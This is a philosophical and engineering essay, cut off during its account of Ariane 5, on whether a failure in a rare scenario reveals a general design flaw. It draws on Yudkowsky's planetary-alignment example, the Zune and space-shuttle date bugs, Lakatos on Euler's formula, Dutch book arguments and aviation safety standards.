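# Does a predictable failure in a rare scenario reveal a general flaw?

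## The argument from the rocket program that fails when the planets align

Engineers who discover that a system would fail under some rare combination of circumstances can estimate how likely those circumstances are and, if the probability is low enough, leave the system alone. Or they can take the failure as a sign that they built the system wrongly, and repair it whatever the odds. The second response depends on inferring that a predictable failure in one scenario, which may never occur, reveals a flaw that extends beyond that scenario.

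Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, gives a short and very plain example of this inference in two articles on Arbital, a website that its makers meant as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and the notice *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains how its pages came to the LessWrong forum.

In a story from Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (present version April 2016), NASA finds that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. The engineers say, "Wow, that sure was a major bug in the program," rather than answering that no such alignment is due for a hundred years. Yudkowsky argues that a correct program does not explode the rocket under any conditions, so an explosion in one specific scenario shows that the program mishandles some more general case. He uses the story to support the omni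 test, which is the question of whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything.

The second version, in Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (August 2017), has a space probe instead of a rocket and seven planets in a row instead of four, and the probe's operating system merely crashes. Yudkowsky adds the argument that NASA controls the probe's code, so it has no reason, whatever the input, to write code that crashes or to tolerate code it can see crashing.

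The example is invented, and neither article cites a real mission or bug report in which NASA faced this decision. It illustrates how Yudkowsky believes careful engineers think, which may or may not match what they do in practice.

### A music player that froze for a day

A real program that failed on a single date helps define the terms. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's portable music player, the Zune, stopped working until the following day. According to an engineer's blog post at Microsoft, the failure affected the 30-gigabyte model, which checked the date as it started up. *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), goes through the code line by line.

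The player stored the date as a count of days since the start of 1980, and a loop converted that count into a year and a day of the year. As long as more than 365 days remained, the loop was supposed to subtract a year's worth and move on to the next year. It subtracted 365 for an ordinary year and 366 for a leap year, but in a leap year it did so only if more than 366 days remained. On 31 December 2008, the 366th day of a leap year, the loop correctly reached 2008 with 366 days left. That was too many for the loop to end but too few for it to subtract a leap year, so it kept repeating without changing anything. A day later 367 days remained, so the loop subtracted 366 and ended normally.

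The freeze was a *failure*, which is when a system does something it was not supposed to do. The *fault* was the defect that caused it, a loop with no exit for one particular value. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an *error* between the two, a wrong state inside the system that may or may not go on to affect the user. It calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, so the Zune's fault was dormant from the day the player went on sale.

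The *trigger* was the date. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied a large operating system during its first two years with customers. They noted that software faults often lie dormant for several years before some condition activates them. They use "trigger" for broad kinds of condition, such as a heavy workload or a restart after a crash, but the word also suits the exact circumstances of one failure. The rarity is in the trigger. The Zune's trigger occurred on one day in four years, but the fault was in every affected player every day.

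A *specification* states what a system must do or must never do. Any sensible specification for a date routine covers all dates, including the last day of a leap year, so the freeze was clearly a failure. The term *edge case* is more contentious. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), complains that companies running driverless cars use it to dismiss embarrassing incidents. In that sense, an edge case is a rare scenario whose failure somebody has judged not to matter for the rest of the system. The opposite judgment is that the failure exposed a *general flaw*, a fault whose cause is not specific to that scenario and which can therefore produce other failures.

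### How likely is it, and what does it show?

The planetary example mixes two separate questions, how likely the scenario is and what the failure shows about the system. An astronomer who has never seen the code could settle the likelihood, and a programmer could work out what is wrong with the code without knowing where the planets are.

Yudkowsky's example favors an engineer who would rely on the calendar, because few events are as predictable as a planetary alignment. If the tables show none for a century, there will be none. His engineers still call the crash a major bug, so their reason must be what the crash shows about the program, rather than doubt about the date.

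People who disagree about such cases are often answering different questions. In the comments under Arbital's copy of *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one reader doubts that designers need to prepare for one part of an AI system becoming vastly more capable than the others, because the reader does not expect such a gap to open unnoticed. Someone replies by asking what would keep the system safe if it did. In a later comment, someone points out that the first reader, named only as Paul, had called the scenario unlikely but had not said it was safe.

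NASA's engineers kept the two questions separate when they dealt with a real fault triggered by the calendar. At midnight on 31 December, the space shuttle's master clock would go back to day 1 while its main computers counted on to day 366, and the same mismatch would occur among the servers at mission control. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, told reporters that the basic operating system dated from the 1970s, when nobody had envisioned a flight across the end of the year (Bergin, 2007, *NASA solves YERO problem for shuttle*). AP noted in November 2006 that no shuttle had ever been in space on 31 December or 1 January.

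Yudkowsky's engineers refuse to consult the calendar, but NASA did so for the flight planned for that December. If the launch of the twelve-day mission slipped past 18 December, it might have to wait until January, according to The Register's *Year-end computer bug could ground Shuttle* (2006). Discovery flew on time and landed before Christmas.

The programme then turned to the fault itself. Moses (2007), in *Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)*, a presentation to the board that controlled the shuttle's requirements, compared three remedies:

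| Remedy | What it required | Moses's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change of year invisible to crew and controllers | Extensive changes to timing services that every flight used | High cost, long schedule, high risk |
| Let every system count on past day 365 | Extensive changes on the ground, and a shuttle out of step with the space station | High cost, long schedule, high risk |
| Reset the shuttle to day 1 by a manual procedure | A small software change and a restart of some ground systems | Reasonable cost, schedule and risk, with some periods not covered |

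Moses recommended the manual reset, which would take the crew less than twenty minutes during a quiet stretch in orbit. The crew could not do it during ascent, rendezvous, undocking or re-entry, so planners would still have to keep those phases away from midnight on New Year's Eve.

This is mixed evidence for the planetary example. NASA did treat the problem as a fault and changed the software, even though no shuttle had encountered the trigger in twenty-five years of flying. But Moses advised against the repair that would have removed the cause, arguing that altering the clocks on every flight was more dangerous than avoiding a few dates.

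### The premises

Yudkowsky does not set out his reasoning in steps. A reconstruction needs four premises, where X is the forbidden behaviour and S is the rare scenario.

1. The system must never do X.
2. In scenario S, the system predictably does X.
3. What makes the system do X in S is not specific to S.
4. Removing the cause is wiser than relying on an estimate that S will not occur.

Conclusion: the engineers should treat the failure as a general flaw.

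Premises 1 and 2 establish that the system has a fault, but not how far it extends. Premise 3 extends it beyond S, and premise 4 adds a policy based on that diagnosis. Someone can accept the diagnosis and reject the policy, as the shuttle's managers more or less did in the end, or fix a bug at once while regarding it as purely local.

**The system must never do X.** Yudkowsky says the probe's software is not supposed to crash, "period", so the rule has no exceptions. It is hard to imagine what an exception would look like for an exploding rocket. Other requirements are less absolute. The shuttle programme did not receive a proposal to write the change of year into its formal requirements until January 2007, and the proposed wording let managers list periods when the changeover should not happen. So the "never" in premise 1 may be a choice that engineers make, and they can consider what compliance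 would require when they make it. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this difficulty by counting it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its intended function badly.

**In S, the system predictably does X.** The Zune meets this condition, since anyone who traces the loop with the number 366 can see it get stuck. In 2016 Yudkowsky made the broader claim that a mere lack of assured reliability in the extreme scenario also exposes a general flaw. That is a much stricter standard, because engineers very often cannot prove that a complicated system would behave well in a strange situation, and lacking a proof is different from having watched the system fail. The four premises require only a demonstrated failure.

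**The cause is not specific to S.** The argument depends mostly on this premise. A failure in S does not by itself imply a general flaw, though Yudkowsky writes as if it did. Suppose a prankster has added one instruction to the probe's software that makes the probe crash if seven planets are in line. The probe must not crash, and in that scenario it predictably does, so premises 1 and 2 are true. But the cause is entirely specific to the scenario, and deleting the instruction would leave the rest of the program exactly as good as it was before.

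The example persuades because nobody writes an instruction to crash when the planets align. A reader who hears that an alignment crashes the code will assume that the cause is more ordinary, perhaps a division by an angle that has shrunk to zero, and that other inputs could trigger it too. That is usually a fair guess, but somebody has to look at the code to confirm it.

Even when the code is available, whether a failure reveals a general flaw can depend on how much one includes in its cause. The Zune's loop would have stuck again on 31 December 2012, so the fault was not specific to 2008. But a reader of the Princeton post relayed an observation that the same source file contained a second, almost identical routine without the mistake, which suggests the fault was very local. If the cause also includes whatever let the loop through Microsoft's quality control, the same weakness may have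 let through other faults unrelated to dates. The Princeton post raises this worry but cannot settle it.

**Removing the cause is wiser than relying on an estimate.** Yudkowsky's reason is that engineers should not depend on their own cleverness to judge what will happen. The loss of Deep Impact, a NASA comet probe, gives him some support. NASA launched it in January 2005 for a six-month mission, but kept using it for years and last heard from it in August 2013. In *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission* (Clark, 2013), the mission's chief scientist, Michael A'Hearn, said that the on-board clock had overflowed after years of running past the design lifetime, which made the computer restart endlessly. JPL's official account, *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013), describes the exact cause as unknown and a problem with time-tagging as only a possible cause.

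Suppose A'Hearn was right and an engineer had spotted the limit before launch. The reply that the clock would not overflow during the mission would have been correct for the mission then planned, but it would have become false once the probe's success led NASA to keep extending its work. Neither A'Hearn nor JPL suggested that anyone had noticed the limit and dismissed it, so the case shows how such an estimate can become wrong, but not how often engineers rely on one. The loss was also limited. The probe had finished its original task eight years earlier, and NASA lost further observation and a possible visit to an asteroid in 2020.

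The shuttle example supports the opposite view, for two reasons. Removing the cause of a failure can itself be risky, and Yudkowsky's remark about controlling the code leaves out that risk. NASA also chose the launch dates, so it did not have to estimate whether a shuttle would be in orbit at New Year. Choosing to avoid a scenario is a good deal safer than predicting that it won't occur, especially where an attacker might cause it on purpose, as in computer security.

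### The word processor

In the 2017 article, Yudkowsky grants that applying the standard might be a poor use of limited resources for the developers of a word processor, if nobody uses the program for critical work and it has no private data to protect. They might reasonably wait for a customer to complain before prioritizing the bug. The standard suits a hundred-million-dollar space probe or the software that moves a nuclear reactor's control rods, and he thinks it suits an advanced AI even better. Failure in these cases is catastrophic, and the builders cannot wait for something to break before they fix it.

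The exception affects premise 4 but not premise 3. A crash in a word processor can have as general a cause as a crash in a space probe, and Yudkowsky says exotic failures always mean the underlying design is broken. If so, the word processor's design is broken too, but its developers can reasonably tolerate that because the damage is small and they can fix it later. So even on his account, what a failure reveals about a system is a separate question from what its owners should do about it.

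He also concedes that systems built to the stricter standard still fail sometimes, but writes that under a laxer one they would have no chance of working on the first try. He gives no figures for that comparison, and the shuttle is at least one counterexample to the second claim, since it flew for a quarter of a century with a clock that could not handle the change from one year to the next.

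## What a single counterexample refutes

Premise 1, that the system must never do X, amounts to the specification "for every scenario s, the system is safe in s". A single scenario in which the system is unsafe refutes that claim, however rarely the scenario occurs, because the claim does not involve probability.

A statistical claim is harder to refute. The Zune's loop got stuck on one day in every 1,461, so "the player works every day" was false from the start. Considering only this fault, "the player works on at least 99.9 per cent of days" was true even on the day the players froze, because they worked on 1,460 of every 1,461 days, or 99.93 per cent.

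Someone who answers a counterexample with "that almost never happens" has switched from defending a universal claim to defending a statistical one. This may be sensible, since many products only need to work nearly always. But the statistical claim needs evidence about how often each scenario occurs, which wasn't needed to refute the universal claim.

A counterexample shows that a claim is not correct in every case, but it does not by itself show that the claim is wrong in some general way. The claim that all prime numbers are odd is false only because of the number 2. Adding "except 2" makes it true, and nobody needs to look for a deeper mistake. The prankster's instruction in the space probe was an isolated exception of this kind. Other exceptions are the first sign of a mistaken assumption, and a famous study of how people tell the difference concerns a formula in geometry.

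### Euler's formula and the picture frame

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Around 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) satisfy V − E + F = 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other solids, and wrote that there could be no doubt about the general rule, though he admitted he had no strict proof.

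In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) retells what happened next as a conversation between a teacher and a class. Many of the pupils' speeches paraphrase real mathematicians, whom he identifies in the footnotes.

One pupil brings in a picture frame made of four wooden bars that meet at diagonal joints. It has 16 corners, eight on the front and eight on the back. It has 32 edges: 16 along the outlines, 8 running from front to back, and 8 at the joints. Each bar has four exposed faces, for a total of 16. So V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 rather than 2, and the formula is false as a claim about all polyhedra. A pupil called Gamma says, "A single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten," and wants to scrap the formula and start again.

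The teacher would rather find out where the proof went wrong. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the proof in 1811, and it has three steps.

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. A cube now has 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, so the total has dropped from 2 to 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total alone. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 is still 1.
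3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face gives 2.

The picture frame fails at step 1 because the hole through its middle makes it impossible to flatten by removing a single face, however stretchy the rubber.

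A proof can also have a bad step even when the formula holds. Gamma points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube takes away a face but no edges or corners. This refutes the original version of step 3, though the cube still obeys the formula. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample, one that refutes a step in the argument, and the picture frame a *global* one, which refutes the conclusion. In engineering, a safety argument can likewise have a flawed step even though nobody has found a scenario in which the system fails.

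The picture frame also shows how a test can miss a fault. Suppose the maker cuts it from a single board, without joints, so that the front and back are each one ring-shaped face. The frame now has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and it would pass a test of the formula because 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. But it passes only because two violations cancel out. The hole lowers the total by two, and each of the two ring-shaped faces raises it by one.

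### Three ways to treat an exception

A pupil called Delta replies that the picture frame was never a polyhedron. He says that for any point in space, at least one plane through it must cut a genuine polyhedron in a single polygon, and no plane through a point in the frame's hole does this. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières proposed this definition in 1890 to exclude solids with tunnels. Lakatos calls redefining a term to exclude a counterexample *monster-barring*. Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. According to a footnote, R. Baltzer had proposed roughly that in the 1860s.

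After a crash, software developers can dismiss the counterexample by declaring that the input was invalid or the use unsupported. Koopman's complaint about the term "edge case" is about much the same move. The move can be honest, because a specification may really have left something unclear. When the class in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* considers a cube with a second cube hollowed out inside it, Delta says that a pregnant woman does not refute the claim that people have one head. That seems fair, since one could reasonably count the hollow cube as two surfaces. But a definition deserves some suspicion if nobody wanted it until the counterexample appeared.

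A related trick is to keep the definition and count the faces differently. One spiky solid has 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 12 corners, so faces minus edges plus corners equals −6. If each side of a spike counts as a separate triangular face, the solid has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, and the result is 2. The mathematician Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that this solid broke the formula. In 1858 he wrote that the formula held for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, and Lakatos suspects that he had begun to see the faces as triangles instead of stars.

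A pupil called Beta accepts that the picture frame is a polyhedron and responds by listing exceptions, restricting the formula to solids without cavities or tunnels. The teacher asks about two tetrahedra joined along an edge, for which the total is 3, and Beta has to add another exclusion. Real mathematicians had the same trouble. Simon Lhuilier published a list of exceptions in 1812–13, and his editor thought the list seemed complete, but Johann Hessel found the joined tetrahedra twenty years later.

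Developers do this when they keep a list of known issues or add a line of code for each input that has caused a crash. It works for the claim that all prime numbers are odd, because there is a proof that 2 is the only exception. Beta has only a list of the exceptions people have found so far, with no proof that the list is complete.

Beta then retreats to the safer-looking claim that the formula holds for all convex solids, meaning those with no dents or holes. This resembles limiting the conditions for using a machine, as NASA did when it kept the shuttle on the ground at New Year. The teacher objects that Beta may have given up many solids that obey the formula, and still has no guarantee that all convex solids do. Beta also admits that the exceptions took so long to appear because people had mostly been looking at convex solids, so the many successful checks, though real, were nearly all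 of the same easy kind.

That matters for statistical claims too, because "most cases" depends on how one counts cases. Henri Poincaré complained that mathematicians had begun inventing bizarre functions merely to embarrass their predecessors. In the same passage, which Lakatos quotes, he conceded that, logically, the strange functions are the most general and the well-behaved ones are special cases. The strange functions seemed rare because people did not meet them in ordinary work. Software developers often say that strange inputs don't come up in ordinary work either.

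**Finding the hidden assumption.** The teacher goes back to Cauchy's proof, finds the step that fails, and makes it a condition. The formula now applies only to "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This condition excludes the picture frame, as well as the nested cubes and the joined tetrahedra, which Beta had to list one by one. Lakatos calls this method *lemma-incorporation*. A lemma is a smaller claim that a proof depends on.

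A pupil then produces another counterexample by putting a small cube on top of a larger one, so that the larger cube's upper face becomes a ring. The new solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3, and it is "simple" by the teacher's definition. This time step 2 fails, because a single line drawn across the ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds a second condition, that any such line must divide the face. Beta had guessed that the faces must be triangular, which would have needlessly excluded the ordinary cube.

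The equivalent for a bug is to trace the failure to the assumption that caused it. Mathematicians can only narrow the theorem, since they cannot alter the solids, but a programmer can either check that the assumption holds before running the code or rewrite the code so that it no longer needs the assumption. If the diagnosis is right, both are better than a list of bad inputs. But as the small cube shows, a correct diagnosis of one failure can leave a quite different fault in place.

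The picture frame turned out to be one of a large family. Başkent (2012), in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, gives the general formula V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes through the solid. A frame with two openings has a total of −2, and each further opening lowers it by two. *Eulerian* solids, whose total is 2, also proved to be a useful category. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the term picked out the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, although the pupils coined it only because the exceptions forced them to. But it objects to Lakatos's belief that such changes in mathematics come from his method of proofs and refutations.

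Başkent reports the historian Teun Koetsier's judgment that Lakatos's story is "highly counterfactual", a tidied version of events that often departs from what mathematicians did. The arithmetic is unaffected, and the example still shows well what each response can achieve. But it is poor evidence of how often a strange exception leads to a general discovery, because Lakatos chose a case in which several exceptions did.

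### The bookmaker nobody meets

Philosophers have long disputed an argument with the same form as the planetary example. The argument concerns degrees of belief, which measure how confident someone is on a scale from 0 to 1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets on which one side loses whatever happens.

Suppose a woman assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had assigned 0.4 to each outcome, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1.

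Her mistake violates the laws of probability. The probability that one of two incompatible things happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities, and something certain must have a probability of 1. It is certain that it will either rain or not, but her numbers add up to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting rates break these laws, some set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss to one side. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955. With suitable restrictions on the bets, no such set of bets can be made against a person whose rates obey the laws.

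The argument's conclusion is that people's beliefs ought to obey the laws of probability. In terms of the planetary example, the clever bookmaker is the rare scenario, the guaranteed loss is the failure, and the inconsistent probabilities are the general flaw.

The obvious objection is that nobody meets such a bookmaker, and anyone who did could refuse to bet. The loss can also be small. In a worked example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), three bets at different times leave the bettor just two cents worse off. Alan Hájek adds that the woman could equally well meet a generous bookmaker who buys both tickets from her at 60 cents each. She would take in $1.20, pay out $1 and be sure of a profit, which Hájek calls a Czech book. If a possible loss counts against her beliefs, it is hard to see why a possible gain should not count in their favor.

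Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. He thought the trouble with such a person was that "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Together, the woman's two tickets guarantee her a dollar tomorrow. She would presumably pay no more than $1 for that dollar if it were offered directly, but she pays $1.20 for it as two tickets. She already values the same thing at two prices, and the bookmaker only takes advantage of this. Brian Skyrms (1987) read Ramsey this way, treating the bet as a dramatic display of an inconsistency that already existed.

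If Ramsey and Skyrms are right, the objection about bookmakers misses the point. Refusing to bet would save the woman 20 cents, but her probabilities would still add up to 1.2. Hájek's generous bookmaker doesn't help her either, since her beliefs are just as inconsistent when he makes his offer.

David Christensen wanted to remove practical gain and loss from the Dutch book argument. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) opens with a comparison to ordinary logic. A person who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" has made a mistake, and Christensen suggests that someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has made much the same one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, a person's beliefs can justify treating certain bets as fair, whether or not the person ever places them. Beliefs that break the laws of probability justify treating a set of bets as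 fair when they cannot all be fair, so the beliefs themselves are defective.

Critics answer that the bets are harder to remove than Christensen supposed. The encyclopedia describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets on its own but refuse the pair, because he could lose both and have to walk home. So two bets can be fair separately and unacceptable together without any inconsistency, but the argument needs to combine them. In 2004 Christensen replied by considering only "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. Critics answer that any defect then lies in the agent's beliefs combined with those unusual preferences, and that the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences.

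Patrick Maher had made a related criticism of Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who also tried to separate the argument from practical concerns. They relied on a notion of fair bets, and Maher argued in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997) that they could not explain fairness without appealing to preferences. Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) grants that Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong to the study of rational belief.

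People who don't know enough mathematics pose a more awkward problem. Under a strict version of the laws of probability, every necessary truth must have a probability of 1. Someone who is only fairly confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they have never heard that it was proved, breaks that rule, and a bookmaker who knows about the proof can guarantee a profit. But the less informed person need not be valuing one thing at two prices, and moderate confidence seems reasonable given what they know. The encyclopedia concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how beliefs guide the evaluation of bets, the argument does establish a defect in the person's evaluations, but it leaves open whether the person is irrational.

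Ramsey's reply is convincing about the rain because we can describe the woman's mistake without mentioning a bookmaker. Her probabilities should add up to 1 and they don't. The person who doubts Fermat's theorem would lose money just as surely, but from ignorance rather than bad addition. The critics are right that the sure loss alone does not distinguish the two cases. An unlikely scenario can display a flaw that was already there, but we still have to identify the flaw separately.

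### Bizarre cases in ethics

Moral philosophers also use unlikely scenarios to refute general principles. In one that Judith Thomson made famous, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs into them. Most people judge that the surgeon must not do it. If they are right, the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives is false, even though surgeons hardly ever face this choice.

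Critics say that such stories give bad advice. The usual example is the ticking bomb, in which torturing a prisoner is certain to produce information that will save thousands of people. Henry Shue objects that the story adds certainties that real cases lack and leaves out what goes wrong in them. In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) accept this as a warning against basing policy on the story, but not as an objection to the story itself. The ticking bomb counts against the principle that torture is always wrong. Someone can give up that principle and still believe that torture is overwhelmingly likely to be wrong in practice, because the story does not affect that statistical claim.

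A counterexample can refute a general claim without showing that the claim fails in every case. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so killing is not always worse than letting someone die. Rachels then applied this conclusion to doctors and dying patients. Shelly Kagan argued that this doesn't follow, because a distinction that makes no difference in one case may still matter in others. In Kagan's own example, a man who lets a swimmer drown to avoid damaging his boat on the rocks behaves badly, but he would behave worse if he ran her over for the same reason. Killing may therefore still be worse than letting die in some cases, possibly including those that involve doctors.

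In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster raises a different doubt, that we may be unable to imagine an outlandish case properly. If so, we cannot apply our moral competence to it, and our reaction is no evidence against the principle. Derek Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is a good candidate for such a case. He cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit expected readers to call this preference irrational, and so to reject the view that only mistaken reasoning can make a desire irrational.

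Stoner and Swartwood, drawing on Sharon Street, doubt that readers know what they are imagining. When Tuesday arrives, the man minds the pain very much and would do anything to undo his plans. He may be irrational, or he may be callous towards a future self who seems like a stranger to him. Until readers can tell which, they should not put much weight on their first reaction.

But strangeness alone does not make a case hard to judge. In another of Stoner and Swartwood's examples, a huge seven-legged creature with a snout steps out of a spaceship and politely asks the way to the library. Hardly anyone will hesitate to say that it would be wrong to kill the creature to find out how it tastes, although the story is sillier than Parfit's. That judgment refutes the principle that only members of the human species matter morally. Stoner and Swartwood therefore ask whether people can form a definite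 judgment about a case, whether they still trust it after some reflection, and whether it conflicts with the principle. These questions seem a better test than whether the case is outlandish, and they keep what is right in Elster's objection.

Even simple cases can divide people. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, mentions Joshua Greene's experiments on an imaginary case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one person. About one in five participants did not approve of diverting it, which is a problem for anyone who treats the majority's reaction as a fact that every moral theory must fit.

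The planetary example avoids these difficulties. NASA's engineers don't have to consult their intuitions about an alignment of four planets, because whether the code makes the engines explode is a matter of fact. They would have a problem like Elster's only if they could not agree on whether the system had done anything wrong in such a strange situation.

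## Design faults and chance failures

Premise 2, that the system predictably does X in scenario S, is about failures that are certain once the trigger occurs, such as the Zune's freeze. It does not cover the failure of a Zune's battery, which shows only that batteries wear out. The maker may know roughly how many batteries will die in a year, but cannot predict whose will die on which day.

### Broken parts and wrong designs

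IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, classifies every failure of such a system as one of two types. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions on a mailing list for safety engineers. A *random hardware failure* occurs at a random time and results from the physical degradation of a part. A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording, though Ladkin notes that another IEC committee defines the term differently.

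Ladkin warns that "random" doesn't have its usual statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." All other failures are systematic, including those caused by mistakes in the safety requirements, in the design or installation of hardware, and in software. According to the standard, ordinary repairs will usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place, and engineers can bring about the failure by simulating that cause. Premise 2 similarly requires that engineers could produce the failure on demand by recreating S.

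According to the standard, the rates of random failures can be predicted with reasonable accuracy. If 1,000 valves run for 10,000 hours each and five wear out, the rate is one failure per two million hours. The next thousand valves should fail at about the same rate in similar use, because the same metal wears in the same way.

A similar record for the Zune would not have revealed the fault. By 30 December 2008, the loop had not frozen any players because none of their hours of use had included the trigger. Its measured failure rate was therefore zero, however many players Microsoft had sold. The standard does not put accurate rates on systematic failures because the events leading to them are hard to predict.

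That reason is weaker once somebody has found the fault and knows its trigger. Yudkowsky's engineers could look up the next alignment, and NASA knew exactly when the shuttle's clocks would disagree. The difficulty is greatest for faults that nobody has found, because nobody knows which triggers to look for. So the standard doesn't directly support engineers who refuse to check when a bug they already understand will be triggered, though it does explain why they can't make the same check for undiscovered faults in the rest of the program.

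### Why a spare does not help

Engineers usually protect against a part breaking by adding a second copy of it. If each of two computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and they break independently, the chance that both break is 1 in 100 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. When both computers run the same program and receive the same data, any input that makes one fail also makes the other fail, so the chance of losing both is the chance of that input. A second Zune of the same model would have been no use on New Year's Eve, but a different make of player, with its own date routine, probably would have worked.

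Aviation rules treat the two kinds of failure differently. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), circular AC 25.1309-1B, is US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe. It tells designers to assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and that such a failure must not be catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. So if a part's failure would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer normally can't defend the design by showing that the part almost never breaks.

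That is very close to Yudkowsky's attitude, but the circular also uses probabilities. Every catastrophic condition, including one that needs several parts to fail, must be "extremely improbable", which in a calculation means an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, or about once in a billion hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 55 years to fly a billion hours. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which might kill a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which might injure some. The FAA introduced such figures in 1982, as aircraft came to depend on more and more critical systems, and it still regards them as a supplement to engineering judgment.

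The rule about single failures has two narrow exceptions. The FAA may accept a single failure that could be catastrophic if this could happen only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote, or if the physics of the failure is so implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. The first exception allows a version of the reply that Yudkowsky's engineers refuse to give. But "extremely remote" elsewhere in the circular means roughly one in ten million flight hours or rarer, so a manufacturer could not use this exception for conditions that are merely unusual.

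The FAA uses "error" for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and says that errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. (Avižienis and colleagues use "error" differently.) A program that correctly carries out a bad instruction has not broken, so a rule about broken parts does not obviously cover it. However, the FAA circular counts any set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. If two identical computers stopped because of the same programming mistake, that would therefore count as one failure, and the designer could not count the second computer as a backup.

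Engineers can look for design mistakes in a simple system by testing everything it does. The circular says this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can determine all the states it could be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. The manufacturer can instead use *development assurance*, planned work to check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The severity of a possible malfunction determines how rigorous this work must be, whereas for a broken part it determines the maximum allowed probability. The circular says it is infeasible at present to quantify mistakes by crews and mechanics, and IEC 61508 says the same about systematic failures in general.

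Under both documents, therefore, a low failure rate does not excuse a design that nobody has checked. But the amount of checking required depends on the possible harm, much as Yudkowsky excuses the developers of a word processor. "Rigorous" also does not require the manufacturer to prove the design correct in every scenario.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the loss in detail. The accident is probably the best real counterpart to the planetary example, because engineers had identified the kind of failure that destroyed the rocket and decided it would not happen.

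The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a spare that the main computer could switch to. They had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from the one used on the earlier Ariane 4.

Some of this software aligned the instruments before launch, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it in the last few seconds. Otherwise the instruments would normally need 45 minutes or more to realign, and a short launch window might close. The board calls such a late stop "rather unlikely", and controllers had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for the feature, but the engineers kept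 it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

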